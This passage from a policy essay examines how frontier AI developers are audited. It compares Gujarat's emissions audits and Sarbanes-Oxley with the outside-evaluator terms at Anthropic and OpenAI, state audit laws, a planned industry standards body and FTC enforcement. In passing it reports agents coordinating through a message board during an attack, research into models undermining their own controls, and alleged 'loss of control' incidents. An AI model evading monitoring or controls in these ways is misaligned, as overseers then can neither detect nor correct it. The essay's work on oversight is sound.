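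The reform came as a package, so its results don't show exactly how much each part contributed. It also depended on an engineer being able to repeat a measurement at the same chimney and find out whether the auditor had lied. AI regulators can't check an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe this way. They could still repeat an auditor's checks on matters of fact, such as whether monitors ran on every test or how long an alert went unanswered. Such checks cover much of what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. They provide evidence of effort and, in part, of control, but they don't reduce uncertainty about the level of risk.

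The rules for company auditors offer a model for a smaller reform. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made an independent board committee, instead of management, responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor. It also created a public body to inspect auditors. Companies under the accord could likewise let the independent board committee choose the external auditor.

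### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The terms they have since agreed on differ considerably.

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

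Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is to help with model evaluations. Anthropic bars evaluators from holding its equity, but Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic that a harsh report could put at risk.

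OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for the results it achieves. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

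Apollo Research has the task closest to the central worry about loss of control. It says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will ask whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Outsiders could check almost none of this from published documents.

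OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Assessors approached by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved for contact must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same report, produced by NPR, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages.

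The Hugging Face attack shows why these limits matter. The on-call staff who found agents using a message board on 27 June knew something their own leaders did not. An assessor who could speak only to approved researchers might never have met those staff, and would have been more likely to find the problem in the internal messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concluded that it falls short of what Sam Altman promised.

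Apollo did win the right to report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and to explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. This makes redactions less damaging because outsiders then know that OpenAI had something to confirm and chose not to. Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on outsiders knowing this.

| Check | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | What the checker can examine | Who sees the result | Who can act on it |
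|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old audits | The factory | The factory | Emissions | State regulator | State regulator |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | A central pool | The state, at random | Emissions | State regulator | State regulator |
| The accord's external audit | Presumably the company | The company | Controls, monitoring and detection | The board committee | The board committee |
| METR at Anthropic | Unclear; METR has previously refused payment for evaluations | Anthropic | Most internal systems | The public, after redactions | Anthropic |
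| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | The public, after redactions | OpenAI |

The AI arrangements are weakest in the last column. METR could publish an alarming report about a model, and Anthropic could still release the model the next day. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious systemic risk, so the same report would be more useful to EU regulators than to US ones.

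The developers also choose their own evaluators, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Random assignment would be hard to copy because so few organisations are qualified. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which should help it compare the two, but a blind spot in its methods would affect what outsiders learn about both.

### Compulsory audits and a standards body

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, so they will no longer be able to put off an audit when they expect a bad result. The developer will presumably still choose and pay the auditor, which would make Gujarat's old system the relevant precedent. Yearly audits are also slow compared with the pace of new models, so they are better suited to checking a company's habits, such as whether it follows its own safety framework, than to assessing its latest model.

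California's AB 1405 would create a state registry where AI auditors enrol and people could report auditors' misconduct. That would make it riskier for an auditor to approve everything, because complaints about its work for one client would stay on record when it moved to the next. The registry wouldn't change who pays auditors, and enrolment alone doesn't prove that an auditor is competent.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could set the standards for such audits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the project in September, and compared the body with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers in the United States. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic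 AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hope to launch it around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of what the AI safety organization planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would do. The organization would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define what the companies' earlier safety promises require of them, and accredit auditors. Its planners haven't decided whether it should test models itself. They don't expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round.

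The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Membership in the new body would be voluntary, nobody would supervise it, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination on safety. The companies it would oversee are designing it. Possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though the planners hadn't yet approached everyone on their list. Either would bring rare expertise, but if Barnes took the post, the body that accredits evaluators would take advice from the head of one.

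Self-regulation has worked better when backed by a regulator. The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because its members knew that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees described how the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. AI developers also have an interest in preventing one another's accidents, but no American agency can yet shut down a frontier model the way the commission shut down Peach Bottom.

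### Punishing false claims

Agencies without authority to regulate AI models can still punish companies for making misleading claims about them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against claims that are likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons. Under the settlement, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. The SEC protects investors in the same way. Also in 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI.

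These sums would be small for a frontier developer, but an FTC settlement usually puts the company under an order, and violating that order can be far more expensive. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion for violating a privacy order it had accepted in 2012.

Such enforcement can also give a voluntary promise some legal weight. Joining Privacy Shield, a set of rules for moving personal data from Europe to the United States, was voluntary, but the FTC pursued companies that falsely claimed to take part. It could presumably do the same if a developer claimed to have carried out the White House Accord but had never hired an auditor. That would make the claim riskier for a careless company than for a careful one, as a credible signal requires.

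Like investors' lawsuits, the threat works best against specific statements, such as a claim to monitor every AI agent, which a single log could disprove. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a share offering can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. A developer that told investors it believed a model was safe, without mentioning that it had skipped the relevant tests, might therefore be liable.

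Stricter enforcement may also lead lawyers to remove every specific claim from a company's publications, so it works better alongside rules that require disclosure. Catastrophic risk is also harder for the FTC to address, because it would have to argue that a false claim about, say, bioweapon safeguards mattered to people buying a chatbot subscription.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was conducting an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The inquiry, which is not a finding that anyone lied, may be most useful for now because the FTC can demand internal documents. Officials could then compare what a company published with what its staff were writing to one another at the time.

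California has gone further and sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged in November that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but if the case proceeds, the state's lawyers will be able to question employees under oath, including those Apollo's team is not allowed to speak to without involving OpenAI.
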